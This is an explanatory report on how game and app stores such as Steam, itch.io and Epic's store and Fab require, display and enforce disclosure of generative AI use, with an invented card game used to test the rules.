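# Disclosure of AI use in games and app-store products: platform rules, practice and consumer response

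## How AI enters a game or app, and what disclosure can mean

Generative AI systems use patterns learned from training data to produce images, sound, text, code or video. Since about 2022, developers of video games and mobile apps have used them to make parts of their products, from character portraits to program code. Most of these products reach buyers through a handful of online stores: Valve's Steam, the largest store for PC games; the console stores run by Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo; and, for phones, Apple's App Store and Google Play. Each store decides whether developers must report their use of AI and whether buyers can see what they report, and governments have begun to add their own rules.

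According to Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI* (2026), someone who buys a game today may have no reliable way of knowing whether a studio used generative AI for the art, voices, code or marketing. Disclosure went from non-existent in 2023 to patchy, and Stuff suggests that worry about copyright drove the change more than any wish to inform players. A rule meant to protect a store from lawsuits may require different disclosures than one meant to help buyers choose.

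### Where AI comes into production

A game is made of assets, which are pieces of content such as textures, voice lines, songs and lines of dialogue. AI tools can now generate nearly every type. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) surveys these tools by medium. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a written description into a picture. Meshy.ai produces textured 3D models from text or an image. Soundraw helps compose music, and ElevenLabs reads a script in a lifelike voice whose accent and emotion the developer can control. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft text and write code. Ternar and colleagues note that cost often holds small studios back in sound and voice, so cheap generators have an obvious appeal there.

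Developers' own statements on Steam cover an even wider range. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a page on a game-discovery site, sorted those statements into 18 categories as of December 2026. Besides illustration, music, voice-over, translation, writing and code, they include store banners and logos, menu icons, sound effects, cutscenes, animation, level layouts, brainstorming and bug-finding. One category is for disclosures that name no specific use. Among well-known games, WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam* lists the life simulation *inZOI*, for texture generation, and *Liar's Bar*, for its characters' synthetic voices. PCGamesN reports that the shooter *Arc Raiders* uses text-to-speech tools for voice lines and callouts. Apps use AI in the same ways. For example, a meditation app may have a synthetic narrator, and a language course may have AI-drawn flashcards.

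Game development software increasingly includes AI tools, so a studio does not always have to look for them elsewhere. On 5 December 2026 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, updated the editor that outside developers use to build their own games inside *Fortnite*. According to Epic Games' *44.00 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* (2026), developers can generate and refine 3D assets in the editor, including character outfits, and can have an AI coding agent of their choice work there. When AI generation is one menu item among many, a studio that wants to report its AI use accurately has to keep a record as it works and ask its contractors, who use the same software, about their use.

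Much of the games industry's AI use does not produce game assets. In its annual survey of more than 2,300 game professionals, GDC (2026), the organiser of the Game Developers Conference, found that 36% used generative AI in their jobs. The most common use among them was research or brainstorming (81%), followed by help with code and everyday tasks such as emails (47% each) and prototyping (35%). Wccftech's article on the same survey, *AI is theft, I have to use it otherwise I'll get fired*, gives much lower figures for uses closer to the finished product: 19% for asset generation and 5% for player-facing features.

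Player-facing content is anything that ships with the game or its marketing and that players see, hear or read. This includes a card illustration or the banner on the game's store page, but not an email to the publisher. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* reports that Valve adopted roughly this boundary for Steam in January 2026 and contrasted such content with "efficiency gains" from tools used behind the scenes.

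Program code and placeholder assets are hard to classify. Code ships with every copy and the whole game depends on it, yet players never read it. A placeholder asset is one that the studio means to replace before release, such as a quick AI picture that shows where a painting will hang. Players never encounter it unless someone forgets to replace it, in which case it becomes an ordinary part of the product.

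### Made in advance, made live, or made by rule

Pre-generated content is anything developers make with AI during development and ship as a fixed part of the product. It includes everything in the preceding examples that reaches the player as a finished file. Live-generated content is anything an AI system produces while the product is running. Steam's form for developers uses the same two categories and, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, asks developers to describe their safeguards only for live-generated content.

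*Fortnite* is an example of live generation. In May 2025 Epic added a Darth Vader character who could talk with players aloud, in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones and with the consent of Jones's estate. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) names Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, and a speech model from ElevenLabs as the systems behind the character. A year later Epic offered outside developers a tool for building such characters.

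The older way to make a character talk is a dialogue tree, in which a writer composes every line and branch. With the tool presented in Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), the developer instead writes a short description of how the character thinks, what it knows and how it behaves, and picks a voice. When a player speaks, a Gemini model processes the audio and generates a text reply, which ElevenLabs' system converts into speech. The exchange can change the game. In Epic's example, a player who has reached a certain level can get the city gates opened by persuading a character. Epic first released the tool for testing only. Multiplayer.it's *Fortnite renderà gli NPC capaci di conversare con i giocatori* reported that 36 *Fortnite* characters would be able to converse this way from 30 July 2026.

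What a developer can disclose depends on when the content is generated. A studio can look at a pre-generated picture before release and repaint a bad hand, and anyone who checks the game afterwards sees the same picture as the buyer. A live-generated character's lines do not exist until a player prompts them, so nobody can review them in advance, and the developer can describe only the system and the limits around it. Epic, for instance, places safety layers on top of the model and forbids developers from building characters that give medical guidance or play a romantic partner.

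Procedural generation also fills games with content that no person placed by hand, but it follows rules written by a designer, who has to work out what makes a good dungeon or a plausible planet. A generative model instead learns its patterns from examples, many of them by artists who never worked on the game. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), which compares players' reviews of the two kinds of game, traces procedural generation in video games back to *Rogue* (1980) and *Elite* (1984), whose programmers used it to fit large, varied worlds into very little memory. *No Man's Sky* (2016) has 18 quintillion planets made this way, which the game computes while the player travels, so content that appears at run time is not a sure sign of generative AI.

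The boundary between generative AI and procedural generation is partly a convention. Bazzaz and Cooper concede that generative AI would count as a branch of procedural generation on a broad definition, and Wccftech reports that 10% in the GDC survey used generative AI for procedural generation. But developers and players treat the two as distinct, and so does Steam. Players vote to attach the "Procedural Generation" tag to a game, while the developer supplies the notice about AI-generated content. Any comparison between the two groups of games therefore sets what players recognised against what developers chose to report.

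### An invented game

Makers rarely give a full account of how they used AI in a product, so it is easier to test a disclosure rule on an invented example. *Ferryman's Hand* is a paid adventure game by a two-person studio, in which the player crosses a flooded country and settles disputes by playing cards. The studio made the card art with an image generator. It wrote the text in English and used a language model to translate it into German and Japanese, with no human proofreader. An AI assistant wrote much of the code. The studio used AI-generated town backgrounds during development, then replaced them before launch with ones painted by an illustrator. One character, the ferryman, has no script. The player types a question, and a language model writes the reply during play.

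| Part of the game | Kind of AI use | Does it reach the player? | What a buyer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card art | Pre-generated | Yes, on nearly every screen | Malformed hands, details that change from card to card |
| German and Japanese text | Pre-generated | Yes, but only in those languages | Wrong or stilted sentences |
| Code | Pre-generated | It runs, but nobody sees it | Nothing directly; at most a bug of unknown cause |
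| Town backgrounds | Placeholder, replaced before launch | No | Nothing, unless an old picture survives in a trailer or a file |
| The ferryman's replies | Live-generated | Yes, different for each player | Answers to questions that no writer could have foreseen |

The last column lists possibilities, based on the kind of evidence that Steam reviewers cite when they accuse a game of using AI. Bazzaz and Cooper found complaints about extra fingers, incoherent anatomy, robotic voices and apparently unchecked translations, and a few reviewers blamed bugs on AI-written code. None of these flaws proves that a studio used AI, since human illustrators also draw hands badly and programmers also write bugs without AI assistants. Undetected AI use is probably a worse problem for the buyer than false suspicion, because a studio that carefully retouches its cards removes the only visible trace. The ferryman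 is the only part of the game where the use of AI is more or less obvious to players.

### What a store does between developer and buyer

Information about AI use passes through the store at several points on its way from the studio to the buyer, and it can be lost at any of them. Steam is the example here because Valve documents its procedure in some detail.

The studio first completes Valve's *Content Survey*, answering questions about general content, then mature content, then generative AI. Steam uses the general-content answers to derive age ratings for several regions. The studio also creates its store page and uploads a build, the version of the game that customers will install. Valve's staff review both in what Valve calls a "brief review process", and Valve's *Review Process* advises developers to submit the store page at least seven business days before they want it live. Reviewers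 install the game on a freshly wiped machine, play it, and compare it with the description, screenshots and trailer. They also check that the game includes every language listed on the store page.

Once the game is on sale, part of what the developer reported becomes public. When Valve announced its AI rules, the trade publication Game Developer wrote that the store page would include much of the information from the survey. Customers have always been able to report a game for legal violations or other problems. For games with live-generated content, Valve added a way to report illegal material through the overlay, the panel that Steam can open on top of a running game. A studio that changes its game after approval has to contact Steam Support before it can edit its survey answers.

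Valve says its team compares the survey answers with the build and the store page, so if the studio behind *Ferryman's Hand* denied all AI use, reviewers might well ask about the ferryman. They would be less likely to ask about the cards. They can confirm that the game has German text but not who or what translated it, and they cannot tell from the running game how the code was written. For most uses of AI, a store therefore depends on the developer's word, and afterwards on customers who suspect something and report it.

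### Three kinds of disclosure

People who argue about whether a game "disclosed" its AI use often have different acts in mind.

Disclosure to the store is what a developer tells the platform, whether or not buyers see it. The store uses it to judge legal risk and decide whether to sell the product. Disclosure to the consumer is a statement about AI use that buyers can read on the store page or in the product itself. A visible notice, tag or section on the store page is usually called an AI label. Provenance marking is machine-readable information in a file that records how a picture or recording was made. It may be a watermark, which is a pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not perceive but software can detect, or signed metadata, which is a record attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering.

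A product can satisfy one of these and fail the others. If the studio behind *Ferryman's Hand* fills in a store's form truthfully but the store does not publish the answers, only the store learns about the AI use. If a store never asks and the studio mentions the AI card art in the closing credits, consumers are informed, but only after they have paid. The image generator may also have marked every card it drew, in which case the files carry a record even if the studio discloses nothing. Few players would find it, since they see cards on a screen and do not open image files. Game engines also commonly convert and repack images on import, which tends to remove attached metadata. The ferryman's replies are even harder to mark, because they are short pieces of text that appear and vanish without leaving an image or sound file.

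Each kind of disclosure can also be true but incomplete. A store-page label reading "some artwork created with AI tools" would be accurate for *Ferryman's Hand*. But it would leave out the translation, which matters to a buyer in Osaka, and the ferryman, who may stop working when the studio stops paying for the language model.

What a buyer ends up knowing therefore depends on four questions, and their order matters. The first is what each store's rules and the law require a studio to disclose. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a missing label is a breach or is permitted. The second is what studios do disclose, which may be less or more than the rules require. The third is who notices AI-made content when it has no label, because only those players can object to what a studio has left out. The fourth is who minds, how much, and whether they object to the AI itself, the poor quality,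 or the lack of disclosure.

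## Steam's rule, from the developer's form to the store page

Before Valve asked developers to disclose AI content, it refused some games for containing it. In June 2023 a developer posting on Reddit as potterharry97 described submitting an early version of a game with a few visibly AI-made pictures. Valve's reviewers replied that the legal ownership of such art was unclear. They would release the game only if the developer confirmed owning the rights to everything in the image generator's training data, which no ordinary user of Midjourney or Stable Diffusion could do. The developer reworked the pictures by hand to remove the obvious signs of AI and resubmitted the game. Valve, still doubtful about the training data, refused it again and returned the submission fee.

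When journalists asked about the refusals that summer, Valve said that it did not want to discourage the use of AI and that its reviews followed existing copyright law. Reviewers could see a game's pictures but not the AI's training data, so they could apply the test only when the AI use was obvious or the developer admitted it. If potterharry97 had retouched the pictures before the first submission, the game would probably have passed.

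In January 2024 Valve replaced the refusals with a disclosure requirement. Developers now had to describe their AI use in a new section of the content survey, the questionnaire they complete before every release. According to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026), Valve would use the answers in its pre-release review and show much of each answer on the store page. Valve expected the change to let it release the vast majority of games that use AI.

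Valve's reviewers also no longer ask where a generator's training images came from. Developers who sell on Steam promise in the Steam Distribution Agreement that their game contains nothing illegal or infringing and that it matches its marketing. Valve tells them that it evaluates AI output as it evaluates all other content, which includes checking it against those promises. A reviewer may still object to a card that shows a recognisable Pokémon, whether a person or an AI tool drew it.

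This was a step back for artists who object to the training itself, since games like the ones Valve had refused in 2023 could now go on sale with a notice. Valve's documentation concedes that many artists are "rightfully concerned about exploitation and misuse". Valve also expects developers to find ethical uses for AI, and it invites anyone planning a release to write in if they think the policy overlooks something important.

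### The rewrite of January 2026

The 2024 wording covered everything a studio made with AI assistance while developing a game, and it gave "art/code/sound/etc" as examples. Read literally, it applied even to studios that had never shown players an AI picture. Tyler Wilde of PC Gamer wondered whether a developer had to report using Photoshop's generative fill for concept art the public would never see, a few snippets of code from Claude, or a marketing employee's ChatGPT spreadsheet. In the 2025 Game Developers Conference survey, cited in VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, 52% of developers worked at companies that used generative AI tools. Putting a notice on every game from those companies would have given buyers very little information.

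On 16 January 2026, Simon Carless, who runs the newsletter GameDiscoverCo, drew attention to a revised form. The table compares the form's wording with that of the older documentation.

| | Wording from 2024 | Form since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | Content created with the help of AI tools during development, or while the game runs | AI-generated content that ships with the game and that players consume, or that the game generates during play |
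| Examples | Art, code, sound | Artwork, sound, narrative, localization |
| Development tools | No exception | Efficiency gains from them are "not the focus" |
| Marketing | Appears only in the promise that the game will match it | The store page and marketing materials count |
| Live-generated content | Developer describes guardrails against illegal content | The same |

Wilde's three cases now fall outside the rule, as long as the concept art stays inside the studio.

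Commentators disagreed about the size of the change. VGC called the rewrite significant, while PCGamesN called it a clarification and WN Hub's *Valve has made minor adjustments to its AI disclosure requirements* described it similarly. The milder descriptions are right for artwork, sound and translation, which developers had to report both before and after the rewrite. But Valve reversed the rule for code, which was in the old list of examples and is missing from the new one. A studio whose only use of AI is a coding assistant therefore no longer has to report it.

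Some of the new text is still open to interpretation. "Not the focus" is weaker than an exemption, and PC Gamer could only presume that it covers coding helpers. The hardest case is vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in everyday language and an AI system writes all the code. That code ships with the game, but players don't see or hear it. A developer who had an AI agent program an entire game but bought the art, music and text from people could plausibly report no AI content, which might surprise someone browsing the store.

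In March 2026, two months after Valve changed the form, its public documentation still used the old, broader definition, which included code. Valve has since aligned the two. By late November 2026, according to The Dispute Index, the documentation said the section covered AI-generated content that ships with a game and is "consumed by players", and it gave the same four examples as the form.

### From the survey to the store page

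A developer preparing a release works through two checklists, one for the store page and one for the build and its configuration. Valve explains in its release guide that the developer clicks "Mark as ready for review" after completing each list. The developer must finish the content survey before submitting either the store page or the build. In the survey's AI section, the developer states whether AI generated any content for the game, its store page or its marketing. If it did, the developer must add a written description, according to WN Hub. Developers word this description themselves, and Valve asks in its documentation for it to be detailed.

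Another question covers content that the game generates during play, including images, audio and text. For this content, the developer must also tell Valve what guardrails keep the AI from generating anything illegal. Guardrails are limits on a system's output, which might be standing instructions to the model, a list of blocked subjects, or a second program that screens each reply before the player sees it. Valve's documentation sets no minimum standard for them and covers only illegal content, so developers decide for themselves whether to stop a character from insulting players or giving away the ending.

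Adult-only sexual content is the one type of live-generated content that Valve refuses outright. Valve says that in handling adult-only sexual games it aims to enforce legal limits, respect developers' creative freedom and meet customers' expectations. It thinks live generation could defeat these aims, and it considers the legal and customer risks too substantial to ship such games "at this time". This fits the way Valve reviews games, because staff can look through an ordinary adult game's scenes before it goes on sale, but a live generator's scenes depend on what each player requests, and some requests may produce images that are illegal to possess. Developers may still sell adult games with pre-generated AI pictures, which Valve reviews by the same standards as drawn ones.

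Valve's reviewers then compare the survey answers with the build and the store page. The Dispute Index reports that on 3 November 2026 Valve said its reviewers look at whether the store page is clear, whether the build matches it, and whether the developer has properly disclosed sensitive content, in which Valve included both mature content and AI use. This is Valve's clearest statement that its staff check AI disclosures. The documentation describes no method for finding omissions beyond comparing the survey answers with the build and the store page.

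Once the game has a public page, the developer's description appears there under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". Steam introduces the text as the developers' own account of how their game uses AI, so Valve is not vouching for it. Valve's documentation does not specify which parts of a description, if any, stay private.

Steam gives little help to buyers who want to avoid or find games that use generative AI. The survey's answers on violence and sex determine how a game appears to each customer, based on their account preferences. Valve's documentation describes no equivalent for AI, so customers who stay within Steam apparently have to open each game's page and read it. In January 2026, GamingOnLinux (2026) was still recommending a browser extension that highlights games with generative AI on Steam, which suggests that the store had no convenient filter of its own. The independent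 database SteamDB also tracks which games carry the notice, so software can collect this information easily.

Even if Valve added a filter, it could sort games only by whether they have a notice. It could not separate a game with one AI-translated menu from a game with an AI-generated cast, because that difference appears only in the developer's written description.

### After approval

After Valve approves a game, a developer who wants to change a survey answer must send Steam Support a summary of what has changed, the answer it affects, and instructions that let a tester reach the new content. This makes it hard for a studio to quietly delete an embarrassing notice after release, but a studio that has paid an illustrator to replace its AI art must also ask Steam Support before it can correct the notice.

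But the procedure starts only when the developer contacts Valve. Many games get new characters, voice lines and songs for years after launch. If the developer does not report these additions, the notice still describes the game as it was at approval.

Player reports are a weak check on undisclosed AI use. The button in the Steam overlay is only for reporting illegal material, so a player who suspects that a portrait is undisclosed AI work has to use Steam's general reporting route and will seldom have proof. Rights holders have separate forms, one for copyright and one for trademarks.

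The rule is least developed in its treatment of developers who leave AI use out of the survey. The survey's documentation sets no specific penalty for a missing or false AI answer. Before release, Valve can withhold approval, and it describes the surveys as a way to find out whether a product "requires any updates". After release, it can investigate a report and take what it calls the necessary next steps, which presumably include removing the game. Valve's content rules also apply to developers who complete the survey fully and honestly. VGC describes disclosure on Steam as a requirement that is in practice voluntary, and Plunkett (2026), in *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room*, dismisses the notices as "milquetoast, voluntary declarations".

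### *Ferryman's Hand* on the form

Steam's rule treats the parts of a single product separately, as the invented card game from the previous section shows. The game's AI-generated card art is the simplest case. The studio has to report it, and would have to even if the art appeared only on the store banner, because the rule also covers marketing.

The German and Japanese translations also belong on the form. Valve now names localization among its examples, whereas the older wording covered it only with an "etc". A German buyer would probably most like to know that no human proofread the translation, but Valve does not specifically ask for this on the form, so a studio could write only that it used AI for translation.

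The 2026 rewrite makes the clearest difference for code. Until January the studio would have had to mention its AI assistant, but it no longer has to.

The studio used AI-generated town backgrounds as placeholders during development, then replaced them with an illustrator's paintings before launch. Valve's older wording required studios to describe such use, but the current wording does not. The studio would have to disclose the backgrounds if one appeared in the trailer or was left in the game where players could see it. A background left unused in the game's files needs no disclosure because players do not consume it, even though it ships with the game. Valve is much stricter about sex and violence. Developers must disclose all adult content in the builds they upload, even if players cannot reach it, so an unused image of a nude would need a disclosure.

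The ferryman requires the longest answer, because the studio has to report that a language model writes his lines during play and explain what stops the model from producing something illegal. The studio also has to decide how to cover the model provider's charge for every exchange. Valve suggests four ways: build it into the price of the game, charge players small amounts as they talk, sell a subscription, or sell a one-time add-on that unlocks unlimited conversation. Whichever it picks, the studio must manage players' access to the service and collect the money through a payment method that Steam supports. None of Valve's questions about AI require the studio to warn buyers that the ferryman will stop talking if the studio stops paying the provider.

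A conscientious studio might disclose that an image generator made the card illustrations, that a language model translated the German and Japanese text, which nobody has proofread, and that an online language model generates one character's replies during play. A less forthcoming studio could write "Some art and text in this game was made with AI". That is also true, and a reviewer would have little ground to reject it unless that character prompted a question.

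### Where the rule rests on the developer's word

Both versions would appear under the same heading, because Valve sets no threshold of quantity. A game needs a notice whether AI made a single icon or every picture, song and line. On a strict reading of the rule, the heading alone is nearly useless to a buyer who would accept the icon but not the rest. That buyer has to rely on the description underneath, which depends on how much the developer chooses to disclose.

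Valve does not prescribe terms for that description, so "AI-assisted" may mean that an artist cleaned up a generated picture or that a program sharpened a hand-drawn one. Developers also do not have to name the tools they used, estimate how much of the content AI produced, or say whether a person checked it. We Love It had to devise its 18 categories before it could compare the notices.

No independent test checks developers' answers, and some developers cannot be sure of the answers themselves. A studio that buys textures from an online marketplace or hires a freelance composer relies on someone else's account of how the work was made, so it may file a false answer in good faith.

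A notice is therefore much stronger evidence that a game uses AI than a missing notice is that it doesn't. Developers have little reason to claim AI use falsely, particularly if they agree with Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, that the label hurts sales, but they may have several reasons not to disclose it. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* finds the notice on more than 41% of the games released on Steam in 2026, but notes that this figure covers only games whose developers disclosed AI use.

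### Valve's response to the rush of games in autumn 2026

The review process meant to check these answers came under strain in the autumn. The October 2026 edition of Steam Next Fest, a regular event where developers offer free demos of unreleased games, had more than 7,000 demos. Developers and players complained that many were "AI slop", meaning low-quality games made with AI. GamesRadar+'s *Valve cracks down on Steam game submission process* quotes the former Valve developer Chet Faliszek calling the store "overwhelmed by slop".

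Two members of Valve's business team, Tom Giardino and Marc Wilkinson, answered questions about AI on 27 October at an event for independent developers in South Korea. *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones* (Lee, 2026) reports that one developer described a new form of extortion, in which people email developers threatening to copy their game with AI and release the copy first unless they are paid. Giardino had not heard of it. He considered it a matter for the police but asked developers to report cases to Valve too. On AI in general, he said "We don't want to be gatekeepers" and left the choice of tools to developers. He added that people had cloned promising games long before AI made it faster, and advised studios to build a community and keep improving the original.

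Wilkinson said so many players had run into poor games because Next Fest shows demos almost at random for its first two days, before personal recommendations take over. He thought many of the articles complaining about a flood of bad games were based on those two days alone. *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架* (薯泥, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site 4Gamers, reports that Valve starts at random to stop developers from gaming the algorithm and to give every demo a fair chance. Wilkinson admitted that the random start also gives exposure to some low-quality work. Giardino recalled that three years earlier he had still been persuading developers to take part by arguing that only 50 or 100 games would be competing for attention.

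Valve prefers to improve its recommendations rather than set new limits on who may publish. This is consistent with its disclosure rule, under which it informs customers of AI use and no longer refuses games because of it. This approach also makes the notice more important, because Valve leaves customers to judge the tools for themselves.

A week later, on 3 November, Valve told developers that reviews were running late. It aims to test each build within three to five days but was taking up to 12 business days, according to VGC's *Steam says it’s ‘running behind’ when reviewing pre-release games* (2026). Valve blamed much of the delay on games that failed their first review and were resubmitted, some of which nobody had run through Steam. Sandy (2026), in *Valve: Steam Reviews Now Up To 12 Business Days*, calculates that a single rejection could delay a launch by nearly a month.

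Valve responded with a stricter checklist. Before a developer submits a build, someone must have played the game through Steam for at least five minutes in the past seven days. The developer must also name any shared software components the game needs, or confirm that it needs none, and fix achievements with missing names or icons. If the store page lists cloud saves, a team member must save a file to show that they work. The checklist now also includes reminders based on the features listed on the store page. For example, a developer who lists several languages must confirm that the build contains them.

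None of these requirements tests whether an AI disclosure is complete, but one change indirectly affects what developers must disclose. They may now add concept art, menus and in-game cinematics to a store page's screenshots if they tag each image with its category and mark at least five others as gameplay. Concept art that once stayed in the studio can therefore become marketing, and the developer must disclose it if AI generated it.

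Coverage of the post seems to conflict on whether it mentions AI. GamesRadar+ writes that it does not, while The Dispute Index reports that Valve names AI use among the things reviewers check for proper disclosure. GamesRadar+ was most likely writing about the reasons for the surge in submissions, which Valve did not connect with AI. The check may matter more now than it did before the delays, because a developer caught with an undisclosed AI voice could lose weeks. It is therefore safer to disclose AI use at the start wherever it is easy to notice. The longer queue adds no reason to disclose uses that nobody can see.

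On 30 November Valve cancelled the Next Fest planned for February 2027. It cited a "recent substantial increase" in games, demos and add-ons, which had slowed its reviews and affected the experience of developers and players. *Valve cancels Steam Next Fest planned for February* (Chalk, 2026) reports that Valve hopes to have improvements ready for the June 2027 event. Valve again did not mention AI. Plunkett considers AI the obvious cause and argues that changes to the recommendation system will not reduce the number of games that developers submit.

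Valve's records can neither confirm nor refute Plunkett's explanation, partly because the rule, as Valve wrote it in January, does not require developers to disclose AI used to write code. The notices show how many developers reported AI art, sound or text, but not how many used AI for programming, which may be the use that has sped up game development most. A vibe-coded puzzle game with purchased art takes up a reviewer's time like any other game, but its developer can submit it without mentioning AI.

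## Other PC stores and the consoles

Steam no longer requires developers to report AI-written code, but itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, asks them to. Stores define AI use differently and show buyers different parts of what developers report. The same game can therefore have an AI label in one store but not in another, even if its developer answered both stores truthfully.

### How itch.io sorts AI content

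itch.io hosts more than a million projects. Besides games, it carries comics and asset packs, which are ready-made pictures, sounds or code that developers use in their own games. A project joins the list of recent releases as soon as its creator publishes the page, so the store depends heavily on creators to describe their work correctly.

On 20 November 2024, itch.io added a "Generative AI disclosure" field to the page where creators edit a project. In *Generative AI Disclosure tagging*, the site administrator leafo (2024) explained that creators first state whether the project contains the results of generative AI. Those who answer yes choose from four categories: graphics, sound, text and dialogue, and code. itch.io then adds the tag "AI Generated" and a further tag for each category they chose. If the creator answers no, the project is tagged "No AI". If the creator hasn't answered,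 it gets neither tag.

itch.io's *Content creator quality guidelines* define generative AI as systems that create new content by learning from large datasets. They exempt algorithms that work without such data, including enemy behaviour, procedural level generation and music that adapts to the action.

itch.io asks every creator to fill in the field but requires it only for asset packs. When the rule began, sellers of asset packs who opened their dashboard met a dialog box that blocked it until they had classified their products. One seller complained of having to do this for a pack from 2016. As PC Gamer's *Indie distribution platform Itch.io now requires asset creators to disclose the use of generative AI* reports, the store started with assets because one seller's answer can affect every developer who uses the pack. The guidelines also cite legal uncertainty about rights in AI-generated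 content. If a character in a pack turns out to resemble somebody else's, the developer who bought it may have to answer for it.

Game developers can skip the AI disclosure field on itch.io, but in its guidelines the store still asks them to state any AI generation clearly in the project description. This request is part of a rule against mass-produced pages, which allows itch.io to hide projects made by algorithms or AI with little human involvement.

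Developers who replied to the announcement argued most about code. leafo's test is whether the AI's output ends up in the project. A programmer who asks ChatGPT a question to learn something can answer no. One who pastes in code that ChatGPT wrote should answer yes, as should one who uses code from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. One developer objected that 90% of projects would get the tag. leafo replied that if 90% of projects used generative AI, the tags ought to reflect that.

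The team behind *Headquarters*, a game with hand-drawn art, used ChatGPT and Copilot for a small part of the code and disclosed it. When the game rose to first place among those tagged "AI Generated", they feared that players would assume its art was AI-generated too. Their artist was upset. The form did not let them withdraw the answer, and they worried that changing it to no would get the game delisted for lying. They would not have had this problem with Steam's current form.

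The four categories also do not distinguish pre-generated from live-generated content, which developers report separately on Steam's form. A developer whose game calls an OpenAI model during play complained that people looking for such games had to search through games whose programmers had only used an AI assistant.

### Searching itch.io, and what a wrong answer costs

At first the answers affected only searches and did not appear on a project's page. itch.io later added them to the page's information box, with links to lists of games that use AI for graphics, audio, text or code. Another link leads to "AI-assisted" games, which in practice means every game whose creator answered yes. Users discussing the announcement found the name misleading because it covers both games that AI generated almost entirely and games with a few lines of generated code.

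Players who want to avoid AI can search for the "No AI" tag. The browse page *Latest released tagged No AI* has listed 104,030 games. But this search also hides every game whose developer never answered the question about AI use. One user estimated that about 1.1 million games on the site had no answer, compared with about 40,000 that declared AI use.

In November 2024 leafo said that negative filtering, which would hide only games tagged as containing AI, was coming soon. The user who made the estimate was still asking for such a filter after the answers had appeared on project pages. The filter would have the opposite weakness of leaving undeclared AI games in the results. Neither search distinguishes developers who used no AI from those who ignored the question, and most games on itch.io seem to come from the second group.

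A "No AI" tag can mislead even when the creator has answered truthfully. The browse page describes these projects as advertised as not using generative AI in their creative process, but creators answer a question about what the project contains. A studio that replaced all its AI placeholder art before release could truthfully answer no, and the browse page's description of its project would still be inaccurate.

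itch.io removes untagged asset packs from its browse pages, search and recommendations, but anyone with the address can still open their pages. leafo confirmed that creators who lie in the disclosure field face the same penalty, including for games. This is milder than removal from sale, but it could be a serious loss for a small developer with no other publicity.

Enforcement was relaxed from the start. leafo planned a grace period, after which the site would probably rely on users' reports, and wrote that it was not a serious problem if a page stayed misclassified for a while. Well after the announcement, a user counted about 15,000 asset packs that still had no answer to the disclosure question.

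Some developers saw little reason to be accurate about disclosure. One advised others to lie, arguing that AI use nobody can detect is safe to hide. Another planned to mark every game as containing AI, whether or not it did, to avoid arguments over purity. This plan is an exception to the general assumption that developers have no motive to claim AI use falsely, and it suggests that a label saying a game contains AI is not quite proof that it does.

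### Epic's game store

The Epic Games Store competes with Steam, Valve's PC game store. In 2023, while Valve was refusing some games with AI art, Epic CEO Tim Sweeney said that Epic's store would accept them, according to The Decoder's *Epic Games Store accepts AI-generated content in games*. Valve now accepts them too, but the two stores still differ in what they show buyers. In late 2025, heise online's *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney considers AI labels pointless* reported that Epic's store did not label or otherwise indicate AI use in a game's development.

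Rock Paper Shotgun's *Epic Games Store launches self-publishing tools for devs* describes how Epic reviews a developer's store page and then the game itself. Epic bans scams, deceptive practices and content that infringes on others' rights, and it may review a page again after complaints. A developer who advertised AI pictures as hand-painted might break the ban on deception, but one who said nothing about them would be much harder to accuse, because these general rules do not treat silence about AI as a false statement.

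Some Epic Games Store pages tell buyers about AI that runs during play. The page for one world-simulation game has a Q&A explaining that a language model generates characters' behaviour, dialogue and story events. Players must supply their own API key, a code that lets the game use their account with an AI provider. The provider may charge them, and the AI features may stop working when their credit runs out. The page also warns that the game may send prompts and gameplay details to the provider.

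A second Epic Games Store page describes a game whose players design cards and can have an image generator illustrate them. It sets out several layers of moderation:

- The game compares the card's name, description and image prompt with a list of protected names.
- The generator rejects requests for sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures.
- Google's image-recognition service scans the finished picture.
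- A member of the team approves it before other players can see it.
- Players can report anything that slips through.

The two pages share several questions almost word for word, including how the game uses AI, how moderation works and how players can report unwanted content. Epic therefore probably supplies the questions, but developers may not have to answer them. For live-generated content, the answers can be more useful than a Steam notice because Valve does not ask developers to tell buyers about running costs. The answers do not cover the AI a studio used to make the rest of the game.

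### Marketplaces where developers are the buyers

Epic follows a different policy on Fab, the marketplace it opened in October 2024 for 3D models, textures and other assets, where sellers must label AI content. Sweeney thinks labels make no sense in game stores but are useful in marketplaces "where buyers need to understand the rights situation", according to GamesRadar's *Opposing Steam's AI disclosures*. A developer who buys a 3D model from Fab will sell copies of it inside a game, and so needs to know whether someone else could claim it or whether anyone may copy it.

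Fab's licence requires sellers to tag content "CreatedWithAI" when generative AI produced "a material portion" of it. In *AI image use*, a thread on Epic's forum, enderSFD asked about a borderline case, a 3D sword that an artist models by hand from an AI-generated picture. A reply quoted the licence but did not settle the question. On a plain reading, the sword needs no tag because the artist made the model and used the picture only as a reference.

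The threshold can cause problems for developers who use the assets. If an artist paints most of a texture pack and generates one small texture with AI, the pack might not be tagged because the AI portion is not material. But Steam has no minimum, so a developer who uses that texture in a game should disclose it there.

Epic has had difficulty enforcing the rule. 80 Level's *This One Fab User Has Over 38,000 AI-Generated Assets* reported that about 10,000 of one seller's products lacked the AI tag. Epic confirmed in its *Update on products generated with AI* that incorrectly marked content violates Fab's terms. Under Fab's technical requirements, updated in March 2026, possible penalties for violations include removal of products and suspension or termination of the seller's account.

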